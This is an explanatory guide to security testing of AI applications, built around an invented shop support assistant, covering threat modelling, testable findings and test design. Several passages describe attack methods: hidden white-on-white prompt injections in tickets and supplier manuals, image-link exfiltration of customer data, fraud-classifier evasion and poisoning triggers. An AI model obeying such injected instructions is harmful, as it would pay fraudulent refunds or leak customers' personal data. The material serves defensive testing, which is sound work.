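# Security testing of AI systems: deriving tests from design review, running them in quality assurance, and measuring coverage

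## What changes when the software under test contains a learned component

Security testing of AI systems means attacking an application under controlled conditions to learn whether a real attacker could make it leak data or act against its owner's interests. These applications contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a large language model, which produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next, and a classifier that sorts card payments into honest and fraudulent. A good deal of ordinary software surrounds either one. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that applications built on language models still consist largely of conventional code, and that conventional tests still work on it.

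### Ordinary quality assurance

Quality assurance is the work a team does to check that software behaves as intended. Its smallest unit is the test case, which consists of a starting state, an input and an expected result. For a function that calculates refunds, a programmer might write that a 40-euro order returned after ten days yields 40 euros, and that the same order returned after a year yields nothing. The test oracle is whatever compares the actual result with the expected one. It can be a simple equality check, as in this example, or a person looking at a screen.

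Once a test passes, the team keeps it as a regression test, which they rerun after a change to see whether something that worked has got worse. Under continuous integration, a server rebuilds the application and reruns these tests every time a programmer submits a change. A release gate makes the decision to release depend on the results, for example by blocking any version that fails a test.

The testing described so far rests on two assumptions. The first is that the same input always gives the same output, so a single run is enough to show whether a test passes, and a new failure points to the latest change. The second is that a specification defines the right output, so somebody can write the oracle before running the test. Conventional software occasionally violates the first assumption. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the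 code. They treat flakiness as a fault to fix, but it is normal when the software contains a learned component.

### An invented example: the shop's support assistant

An online shop might answer its customers through an automated support assistant. When a customer writes a ticket to report that a kettle arrived broken, the application stores the ticket and assembles a prompt, the text that the language model receives, from the shop's standing instructions, the ticket and any earlier messages in the conversation. It sends the prompt to a language model that an outside company hosts. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, a function in the shop's ordinary software that the model can invoke by name. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final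 reply. Engineers call a language model that works in such a loop an agent.

| Part | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket store | Messages from customers | The ticket and the conversation so far, into the prompt |
| Language model (learned) | The assembled prompt, including tool results | Replies and requests to use tools |
| Document search | Keywords from the model | Passages from policies, product manuals and staff notes, into the prompt |
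| Refund service | An order number and an amount from the model | A payment, or an entry in a queue for staff |
| Fraud classifier (learned) | Details of the refund request and the customer's account | A score between 0 and 1, to the refund service |
| Email service | An address and a text from the model | A message to that address |

The shop trained the fraud classifier itself, on past refund requests that employees had marked as honest or fraudulent. If the classifier's score for a new request falls below a fixed limit, the refund service pays at once. Otherwise, an employee decides.

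### The same input, different outputs

If a tester submits the broken-kettle ticket twice without any change to the code, the assistant may refund the order on one run and ask for a photograph on the other. This variation is called non-determinism, and it has several sources.

The best known is sampling. At each step a language model computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

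pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are in play, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero the probability approaches 100%, and at a setting of zero the server simply takes the top token.

Setting the temperature to zero does not, in practice, make a model's answers repeatable. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which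 a chip adds numbers can change the sum, and that order depends on how many requests, including other users' requests, the server is processing together. With routines that hold the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test on a smaller model the fastest such version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

A team that runs its own model can accept that tradeoff, but the shop can't because it uses a hosted model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and that Anthropic's documentation warns of different outputs for identical inputs even at temperature zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

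Testing at temperature zero also has a drawback when the live assistant runs at a higher temperature, because the tester is then examining a different system. *GYROval* relays a worked example from Miller's writing on the statistics of evaluations, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 in a true/false task shifted the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

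The variation sometimes matters very little. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of a program per experiment, but all were correct and differed only in variable names, comments and layout. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise has a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that the troublesome cases for a security tester are those where the model is about equally likely to comply with an attacker or refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that models that reason at length before answering are especially susceptible, since a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

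Sampling and rounding make results vary even when the model stays the same, but a hosted model can also change without notice to its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months, sending the letter "x" and comparing the probabilities returned for the next token. The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which a customer might expect to be the most stable, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The changes are inferred statistically, and the method can't tell a new model from new hardware. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. Monitoring costs an estimated 14 cents per endpoint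 per year, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need them. It looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model then visibly shifts the output.

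Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a fault that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached a misconfigured server was likely to reach it again. A customer's tests during those weeks could easily have reached only correctly configured servers.

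The surrounding software matters as much as the model, and changing it can make the system behave worse even if the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the trouble to a change in how the program handled conversation history. The program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made it keep discarding reasoning on every turn after that. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests (tests of single functions) and end-to-end tests (tests of the whole application), and the engineers needed over a week to find the cause. A separate change, which added an instruction to keep answers short, showed no visible regression in several weeks of internal testing,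 but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

Conversation history causes variation even without bugs, because the model receives the second message in a conversation with the first one attached. Tool results also cause variation. If an employee edits the returns policy on Tuesday, the document search gives the shop's assistant different passages on Wednesday, and the same ticket no longer produces quite the same input. A tester can record or freeze the history and the tool results. Testers can account for sampling by repeating runs, but those runs can't reveal changes the provider makes later.

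### No specification of the right answer

Hundreds of replies to the broken-kettle ticket would be acceptable, and no list of them exists. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued". A tester has to judge a spread of outputs, so checking that one output equals one expected value no longer serves as an oracle. Ma and colleagues suggest replacing that check with measures of similarity in meaning or with a second language model that scores the answers, and stating the requirement as a rate. In their example, a model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same programming task and should produce working code for at least 95.

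The fraud classifier has the same problem in another form. Each past request was either legitimate or fraudulent, so right answers exist, but nobody could write down a rule that produces them, which is why the shop trained a classifier.

Still, these assumptions fail only in some places. Ma and colleagues divide an application into three layers. The outer shell holds the interfaces and tools, which in the shop are the refund and email services, and the usual tests apply to it. The orchestration layer assembles prompts and manages the conversation. Ordinary tests can check its logic but not the quality of the prompts it produces. Only the model needs statistical methods throughout. Ma and colleagues add that testing each layer separately is not enough because many faults arise between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble a prompt and cause the model to produce nonsense.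 Testers are adapting. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) has issued a second version of its certificate in AI testing that covers probabilistic behaviour and non-determinism.

### The recurring threats

Most of the terms for attacks on learned components come from *AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance.

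In an evasion attack, the attacker constructs an input that makes a model do its task wrongly, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might misspell words to get past a filter. Poisoning happens before the model goes into use. The attacker either corrupts the examples the model learns from (data poisoning) or tampers with the model itself (model poisoning), for instance by substituting an altered file in the supply chain.

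Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream. The injection is direct if the attacker writes to the model, and indirect if the text arrives in documents, web pages or tool results that the application fetches. OWASP gives the example of a support-desk ticket containing an instruction to look up the main database password and put it in the answer, written in white on a white background so that human readers don't see it.

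Two kinds of harm commonly follow. In data disclosure, the output reveals sensitive information from the training data, the prompt or a retrieved document. In tool misuse, an agent calls a function it should not call, or calls one with values an attacker chose. Testers should distinguish the means of attack from the harm, since a model can follow an injected instruction without causing damage if the surrounding software blocks the resulting action.

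### Three strategies, and what each would miss alone

OWASP bases the security testing of AI systems on three strategies. One is conventional security testing, often called penetration testing, which looks for ordinary flaws in the ordinary software. In the shop, it would show whether somebody could call the refund service directly without logging in. But if the text of a ticket causes the model to request an undeserved refund, the request still comes from the right program, in the right format, with valid credentials. A penetration tester who examines only the code would find no flaw.

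Model performance validation checks a model against inputs and outputs that represent its intended behaviour. Security testers use it to detect lasting changes to the model, since poisoning that damages the fraud classifier may lower its accuracy on known cases. But an attacker's inputs are not typical of intended use. A classifier could be right about 99 ordinary requests in 100 and wrong about every request that a careful fraudster composes. Poisoning that takes effect only on a rare trigger would also leave its accuracy on ordinary requests unchanged.

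The remaining method is to simulate attacks on the model by sending it evasive inputs and injected instructions. Used alone, these tests would miss an ordinary programming error in the refund service. An assistant that refused every request would also pass them all, which is why OWASP calls for tests with harmless inputs as well. It also advises testers to confirm that each control (a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack) works under normal conditions before they attack it. Otherwise they can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. Testers use threat modelling, the study of who might attack what and by which route, to decide which attacks are worth simulating.

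In practice, teams neglect the simulated attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. Of these, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests, and 95 (60.5%) had some test aimed at security or safety, such as a check that a browser agent cannot open a forbidden site. Only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) or similar adversarial input. The researchers recorded whether such tests existed, not whether they worked, and companies may test more in private than these projects do in public. Huo and colleagues cite a count of individual tests in open-source agent projects, in which roughly 7–8% were aimed at security, performance and other non-functional requirements. Dai and colleagues found approval or authorisation controls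 far more often than adversarial tests, in 142 of the 152 projects where an agent could reach similar powers by several routes.

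## Reviewing the design and recording findings that can be tested

A design review is a structured examination of a system's planned or actual architecture for security weaknesses. The usual method is threat modelling, which produces a record of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by which routes, and which controls guard against those attacks. This record, called a threat model, helps testers choose which attacks to simulate. Each weakness or doubtful assumption that the reviewers write down is a finding.

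According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

### Drawing the system

Reviewers usually start with a data flow diagram. According to *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), all styles of the diagram share four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the application), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the shop, customers, suppliers and the company that hosts the language model are external entities. The refund service is a process and the ticket store is a data store.

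Even a modest system can produce a crowded diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined a small company's program that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

In its 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. Reviewers need to know how the application assembles prompts, which outside sources it reads, which tools the model can use, and where a human must approve an action. They also need to know what enforces that approval. Asking about all this in the shop turns up three facts that a list of parts would not show:

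- Suppliers maintain their own product manuals through a web portal, and the document search indexes whatever they upload.
- The shop's website displays the assistant's replies as formatted text with working links and images, so the customer's browser acts on what the model writes.
- The standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, tell the model to pass any refund above 100 euros to an employee. Nothing in the refund service checks the amount.

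Next, the reviewers mark the trust boundaries, the places where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. In conventional software these are fairly easy to find, such as where the public website calls an internal database. Microsoft argues in a February 2026 article that AI systems collapse such boundaries, because unsafe input can enter through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, stored memory and external services. Its threat modelling guidance therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. In the shop's system, the prompt combines a customer's ticket, a supplier's manual and the shop's own instructions.

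The connection between the model and the refund service is also a boundary, though an easily overlooked one, because text the model has read from a stranger may have influenced any request it makes.

The reviewers also list assets and attackers. Microsoft recommends starting with the assets, including abstract ones such as the integrity of the agent's actions, and asking what the system must never do. The shop might decide that the assistant must never pay out on an expired order or show one customer's data to another. Its plausible attackers are customers with a single account, fraudsters with many, and suppliers or people who have stolen a supplier's password. Each attacker's access matters more than their skill. For example, a supplier can't write to the ticket store but can put text in front of every customer who asks about a kettle.

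### Asking what can go wrong

The reviewers ask how an attacker could cause harm at each element and boundary. The most common aid is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 and Microsoft popularised.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A fraudster opens a ticket in another customer's name |
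| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | An intruder alters the price in an order record |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies requesting a refund, and no log links the payment to a ticket |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data they have no right to see | A staff note about one customer appears in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Thousands of very long tickets exhaust the budget for the language model |
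| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | A customer obtains a refund that only an employee may approve |

Which categories apply depends on the type of element. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, takes the standard scheme from Adam Shostack's textbook. In that scheme, all six categories apply to a process, spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or store. For the email system described above, that makes 10 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 34 × 3 = 166 questions. Many have quick answers, but the number helps explain why teams find the method slow.

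STRIDE has a category for almost any harm, but the reviewer still has to think of the attack. Suppose a customer's ticket contains an injected instruction. The customer has logged in legitimately and the ticket arrives unaltered, so a reviewer who checks that data flow for tampering finds nothing wrong. The harm occurs later, as elevation of privilege at the refund service.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found a real case of this gap. One method they tried, the AI-as-a-Service framework, combines STRIDE with a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning and model theft. Using it, they identified no prompt injection threat in any of the four AI-assisted processes they analysed, although the system was built to read emails from outsiders.

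Reviewers use threat lists made for learned components. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, whose first full version came out in November 2025, has a threat-modelling chapter that maps threats onto an AI system's architecture. It also defines 32 tests, with 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. A reviewer can use the test names as prompts to consider indirect prompt injection at the document search, limits on agentic behaviour at the refund service, and evasion at the fraud classifier. Some of the tests, such as those for bias and explainability, have little to do with security.

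A shorter list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) updated in September. Prompt injection remains first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the other categories as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many search systems store text), and improper output handling. The list is about language models and has no entry for fooling a fraud classifier, so a team that used it alone would leave half of the shop's learned components unexamined.

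These lists do not replace STRIDE either. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, an older Microsoft guide, warns that neglecting traditional threats makes attacks on the learned component easier. For example, an intruder who can write to the classifier's training data through a badly protected database does not need a subtle evasion attack.

### What makes a finding testable

A review might end with the sentence "the model may be manipulated". That is true of every application with a language model in it, and no test could show it to be false. A tester who receives it doesn't know what to send, where to send it or what to look at afterwards. A testable finding answers those questions in six fields:

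- **Attacker**: who acts, and what access and knowledge they start with. This sets what the tester is allowed to do.
- **Entry route**: where the attacker's data enters and how it travels to the point of harm.
- **Asset**: what the attacker could steal, change or spend.
- **Control relied on**: the measure that is there to prevent the harm, or "none".
- **Claim that must hold**: a statement about the system that an observation could contradict.
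- **Severity**: how bad it would be if the claim were false.

Verreydt and colleagues propose similar criteria for a useful threat description. It should be actionable (it pinpoints the design flaw and proposes a remedy), motivated (it argues why the threat matters) and instantiated (it fits the system at hand). Their counterexamples come from language models that analysed a face-recognition login. ChatGPT warned of attackers who "repeatedly try different feature vectors" and advised limiting the number of attempts, which is standard advice for any login. STRIDE-GPT, a threat modelling tool, listed a control as a threat when it recommended logging all authentication attempts.

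Many teams rate severity by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for large-scale AI systems because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priority by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response, so that frequent failures get automated controls and rare, severe ones may get human review. This advice is also sound for a shop that handles 2,000 tickets a day. A one-in-a-million accident would happen there only about once in 500 days, but an attacker who finds a rare wording that works will send it again.

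Severity also depends on the application. An injected instruction that would only produce an embarrassing reply from a chatbot can cost the operator money if the model has a refund tool. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 publications on attacks and defences, classifies threats by both severity and the kind of system they concern.

### Six findings for the shop

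| Finding | Attacker and entry route | Asset | Control relied on | Claim that must hold | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: ticket text can trigger a refund | A customer, through the text of a ticket | Money | The model's application of the returns policy | No ticket causes a payment on an order whose return period has ended | High |
| F2: search can return another customer's records | A customer, through a question that makes the model search staff notes | Personal data | A filter that uses customer numbers typed in by employees | A search for one customer's ticket returns no note about another customer, whatever the keywords | High |
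| F3: the refund limit exists only in the system prompt | A customer, through the text of a ticket | Money | One sentence in the system prompt | The refund service pays no more than 100 euros without an employee's approval, whatever the model requests | Critical |
| F4: links in rendered output can leak data | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt, through a link or image in the reply | Personal data | None | A displayed reply contains no link or image address outside a list of approved sites | High |
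| F5: the fraud classifier can be evaded | A fraudster with several accounts, through the details of refund requests | Money | The limit on the classifier's score | Of the fraudulent requests that the classifier stops, at most 5% pass within 20 attempts at changing details that customers control | Medium |
| F6: suppliers can edit indexed documents | A supplier, or someone with a supplier's password, through a product manual | Money and personal data | An employee's approval of the first upload, but not of later edits | No instruction in a manual causes a refund or an email | Critical |

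The wording of a claim largely determines how hard it is to test. F2 is about the search filter, which is ordinary software and treats the same query the same way every time. If F2 had instead read "the assistant never reveals another customer's data", testers would have had to try repeatedly to make the model reveal it, and they still couldn't have been certain that it never would. Meeting the stricter claim about the filter also protects the shop better, because a note that never enters the prompt can't leak from it.

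The reviewers already know that the claim in F3 is false, because they have seen that the refund service doesn't check amounts. The repair is to move the limit into the service's code. They still record the finding so that a test can check whether the limit works and whether a later change removes it. Microsoft's guidance favours this kind of repair and recommends controls designed on the assumption that the model may misunderstand what people want, such as minimal access to tools, lists of permitted destinations, and human approval for risky or irreversible actions.

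F4 describes an attack that may not require the customer to click on anything. An injected instruction tells the model to end its reply with an image whose URL contains the customer's home address. When the browser displays the reply, it requests the image, and the attacker's server records the URL. Loading images only from an approved list of sites stops this regardless of what the model writes.

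F5 contains a percentage because no classifier is right every time. A claim of zero evasions would fail at once, and the team would learn little from it. The figures of 5% and 20 attempts are business decisions, which the shop would base on how much it can afford to lose. The fraudster also gets useful feedback, because the speed of the payment suggests which side of the limit the score fell on.

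F6 ranks above F1, although both involve injected text, because a single edit to a kettle manual can reach every customer who asks about that kettle, and those customers have done nothing suspicious. A customer who writes a malicious ticket has to do it from a personal account, one ticket at a time. The employee's approval gives less protection than it appears to, even for first uploads, because a manual can hide white-on-white text as easily as a ticket can.

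### Requirements written to be tested

Teams can take some of their claims from OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which reached version 1.0 in 2026. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering topics from training data to monitoring. Every requirement is meant to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable", and each has a number that a finding or contract can cite. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The standard's wiki lists the attacks each requirement addresses, the steps for checking it and the known gaps.

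The requirements come in three levels. Level 1 contains the baseline controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. The shop's assistant serves customers and processes personal data, so it belongs at Level 2.

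A requirement in the standard does not replace a finding about the system under review. The credentials requirement is easy to check, but changing them once every ten years would satisfy its wording. The standard also doesn't account for details specific to this shop, such as letting suppliers edit manuals. OWASP states that AISVS does not define a method for assessing risk. It works best as a second pass, after the reviewers have their own findings. They might use the chapter on adversarial robustness to make F5 more precise, then read the remaining chapters for controls they forgot to ask about.

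### How good threat models are

There is little evidence on the quality of threat models, partly because, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues note, the field lacks both established metrics and a common benchmark. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) adds that threat analysis cannot guarantee completeness, so practitioners lose time rechecking the material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing.

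The study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is the closest to the shop's situation. They applied three methods designed for AI systems to the email program and compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10. Two of the methods found prompt injection, and all three found poisoning, information disclosure and denial of service. None found a threat in the categories of supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation. A shop that relied on any of them could easily have missed F3 (excessive agency) and F4 (improper output handling). Excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third place in OWASP's list.

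The study covered one system, and the researchers decided which threat belonged in which category. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods from a written report, without using them. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that a development team can learn something even from an incomplete method. For regular use, the developers wanted templates, short training and a connection to their ticketing system.

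Language models can also draft threat models, though how well they do depends on the measure used. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications built with deliberate security flaws, one of them a mock bank with an AI customer-support feature. An expert then counted how many of the 70 known flaws matched at least one predicted threat. ThreMoLIA covered 65 in its best configuration, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all 10 flaws in the bank's AI support feature, while Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

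The score counts only hits, so a tool could do well by producing a very long list. The 65 also depends on merging two configurations. Of the bank's 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the diagram alone, 54 with some documentation and 52 with more. Merging the last two results raised the total to 58. A team that drafts with a language model should therefore run it several times and pool the results.

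LLM-based tools look weaker when compared with human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, produced by six tools for two biometric login systems, with the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall and were weakest on the threats that experts had found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on a narrower task, sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable.

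These results are compatible because deliberately vulnerable applications tend to contain textbook flaws, which appear often in a model's training data, while experts often identify threats specific to one system. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a model can only analyze the system it is shown, so the draft will not include F6 if nobody mentions the supplier portal.

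### How reviews go wrong

Missing flows are the most damaging error because they carry through to every later step. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes student teams that drew only a high-level diagram, without all the components and trust boundaries. Some proposed remedies for single components but none for threats that arise from interactions between components. Professionals have some of the same difficulty. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts using STRIDE tended to overlook threats.

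The shop's six findings contain such a gap. The email service sends messages to any address the model supplies, so an injected instruction could cause it to email a customer's data to a stranger. F6 covers this attack when the instruction is in a manual, but no finding covers it when the instruction arrives in a ticket, for example in text a customer has pasted from a fraudulent website, so the team could test all six findings without trying that route. Tracing each tool's inputs back to whoever can influence them would have exposed the gap.

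Generic lists fail in the opposite way. If reviewers copy ten categories from OWASP and write "applicable" beside each, the review looks thorough but gives a tester nothing to do. Reviewers can check a finding by replacing the shop's name with a hospital's. If the finding still reads equally well, it needs more detail about the shop's own system.

Finally, the diagram can stop matching the system. Microsoft observes that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional reviews. Suppose a programmer gives the shop's assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses. The work may take only an afternoon, but it creates a way to steal parcels that no recorded finding covers. In *Complete AI threat modeling*, Microsoft tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. If the shop keeps its list of tool permissions in a file beside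 the code, a short script can compare that file with the tools the application offers the model and request a new review whenever they differ. The script won't detect that a supplier has gained access to a new folder, so someone still has to check the diagram with the people who run the system.

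## Writing tests from the findings

A test case describes how to check a finding in enough detail that another person or a script can repeat the check exactly. The tester also has to make sure that a pass reflects the system's security, because a badly built test can pass for unrelated reasons.

### The parts of a test case

Each test case for the shop has eight parts:

- **Finding**: the number of the finding whose claim the test could contradict.
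- **Starting state**: the accounts, orders, documents and earlier messages that exist before the attack.
- **Attacker's input**: what the tester sends, described by type and goal.
- **Route**: the place where the input enters the system.
- **Forbidden outcome**: the event that would show the claim to be false.
- **Detection**: the record or check that reveals whether that event occurred.
- **Harmless counterpart**: a similar but legitimate request that must still work.
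- **Configuration**: the versions and settings of everything that takes part.

In F1, the forbidden outcome is a payment on an order whose return period has ended, so the starting state must include such an order. The refund service runs the fraud classifier before it pays, and a request from a new account may well score above the limit. It would then go to an employee, no payment would follow, and the test would pass even though the model had done what the attacker wanted. The tester therefore uses an account with a long, honest history and confirms beforehand that its refund requests score low.

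The assistant's reply is poor evidence of what happened. It may report a refund that the model never requested, or omit one that it did. OWASP advises testers to look for downstream effects where they occur, so the shop's test checks the payment records. It also logs every tool request, including emails and refused refunds. A refused refund shows that the model followed the injected instruction and that only the refund service prevented the refund. If no record shows what happened, a person or another model has to judge the reply, and either can be wrong.

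The test configuration should match the live system, including the model version, prompts, tools and permissions, because a test of an outdated system prompt is weak evidence of how the current assistant behaves.

### Testing a control without the model

Before writing any attack, the tester should check whether the control in the finding can be tested without the language model. If it can, a single run shows whether the control works.

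In F3, the clearest case, the claim is that the refund service pays no more than 100 euros without an employee's approval, whatever the model requests. The tester writes a request for a 150-euro refund in the format the model would use and sends it straight to the tool gateway, the software that passes the model's requests to the services. OWASP recommends this kind of test for every agent.

The test is relevant even though customers can't reach the gateway, because the model can, and the model's input includes what customers write. The handmade request stands in for whatever an attacker might eventually get the model to send, so the tester doesn't have to find wording that would make the model send it.

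The shop's current system fails the test because the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, which has no effect on a request that doesn't come from the model. The test is designed to fail any control that exists only in a prompt. OWASP's *General controls*, another chapter of the AI Exchange, states that such policies "are not enforceable controls" and tells developers to enforce permissions in the software behind the model.

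Once the programmers have moved the limit into the refund service, the tester can try harder cases, several of which follow from that chapter's advice:

- A refund of exactly 100 euros should go through, and one of 100.01 euros should wait for an employee.
- Two refunds of 75 euros on the same order each respect the limit but exceed it together. F3 doesn't state whether the limit applies to a payment or to an order, so the tester has to ask the reviewers.
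- An employee approves 120 euros, and a request for 1,200 euros then arrives with the same approval attached. The service should reject it.
- A request names another customer's order. Its format is perfect, so a format check won't stop it. The service has to compare the order with the customer who opened the ticket.
- The fraud classifier is offline. The service should send the request to an employee and not pay by default.

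To test F2, the document search finding, the tester queries the index directly with one customer's credentials, using keywords that match a staff note about another customer. The test fails if the search returns the note, even if the model would have declined to repeat it. In OWASP's view, the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

The test data for F2 should include at least one misfiled note, because the search filter relies on customer numbers that employees type in by hand. If a note about customer A carries customer B's number, the filter will show it to B, which breaks the claim even though the code has no bug. A test that uses only correctly numbered notes would miss this. Another useful check is to delete a note and search for it again, since a copy may survive in the index or in a cache.

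Part of F4 can also be tested without a model. The tester gives the shop's website a prepared reply containing an image address outside the approved list, then checks whether the browser requests the image.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts with output testing rather than with the controls. Output testing treats the application as a closed box. Component testing of filters, prompts and retrieval follows, particularly when the output results are poor. That order suits a team that doesn't yet know where its weaknesses are. A team with findings can start with the controls because it already knows which one to examine, and because a passed output test might only mean that the tester didn't find the wording that would expose the weakness. The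 shop needs both kinds of test, since a refund service that enforces its limit can still pay 90 euros on an expired order.

### Making sure the attack arrives

F1 and F6 depend on what the model does with hostile text, so their tests have to include the model. The text must also reach the model the way a real attacker's text would. Pasting a malicious passage into the prompt skips the upload, the file conversion and the search. Even when the tester uploads the passage, the assistant may behave well only because the search never found it.

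*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers who submit text through legitimate channels that feed a knowledge base, such as product reviews and support tickets, so they don't need to break in. A defence that inspects only the user's message misses this text.

For F6, the tester edits a kettle manual through the supplier portal and puts a unique, meaningless marker word near the injected instruction. The marker lets the tester follow the passage through the system.

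| Stage | What the tester checks | What it means if the passage gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The portal accepts the edited manual | The portal rejected the file |
| Indexing | The marker and the instruction are both in the index | File conversion or cleaning removed the text |
| Retrieval | A realistic ticket about the kettle brings up the passage | Other passages ranked higher |
| Prompt assembly | The passage is in the text sent to the model | A filter or a length limit cut it |
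| Tool request | The model requests a refund or an email | The model resisted on this run |
| Effect | The service pays or sends | The service's own control blocked the request |

A test run can count as evidence of the model's resistance only if the attack reaches the model. If the attack fails earlier, for example because file conversion reliably strips white-on-white text, the system may still be protected, but by a different control that the next software update might remove.

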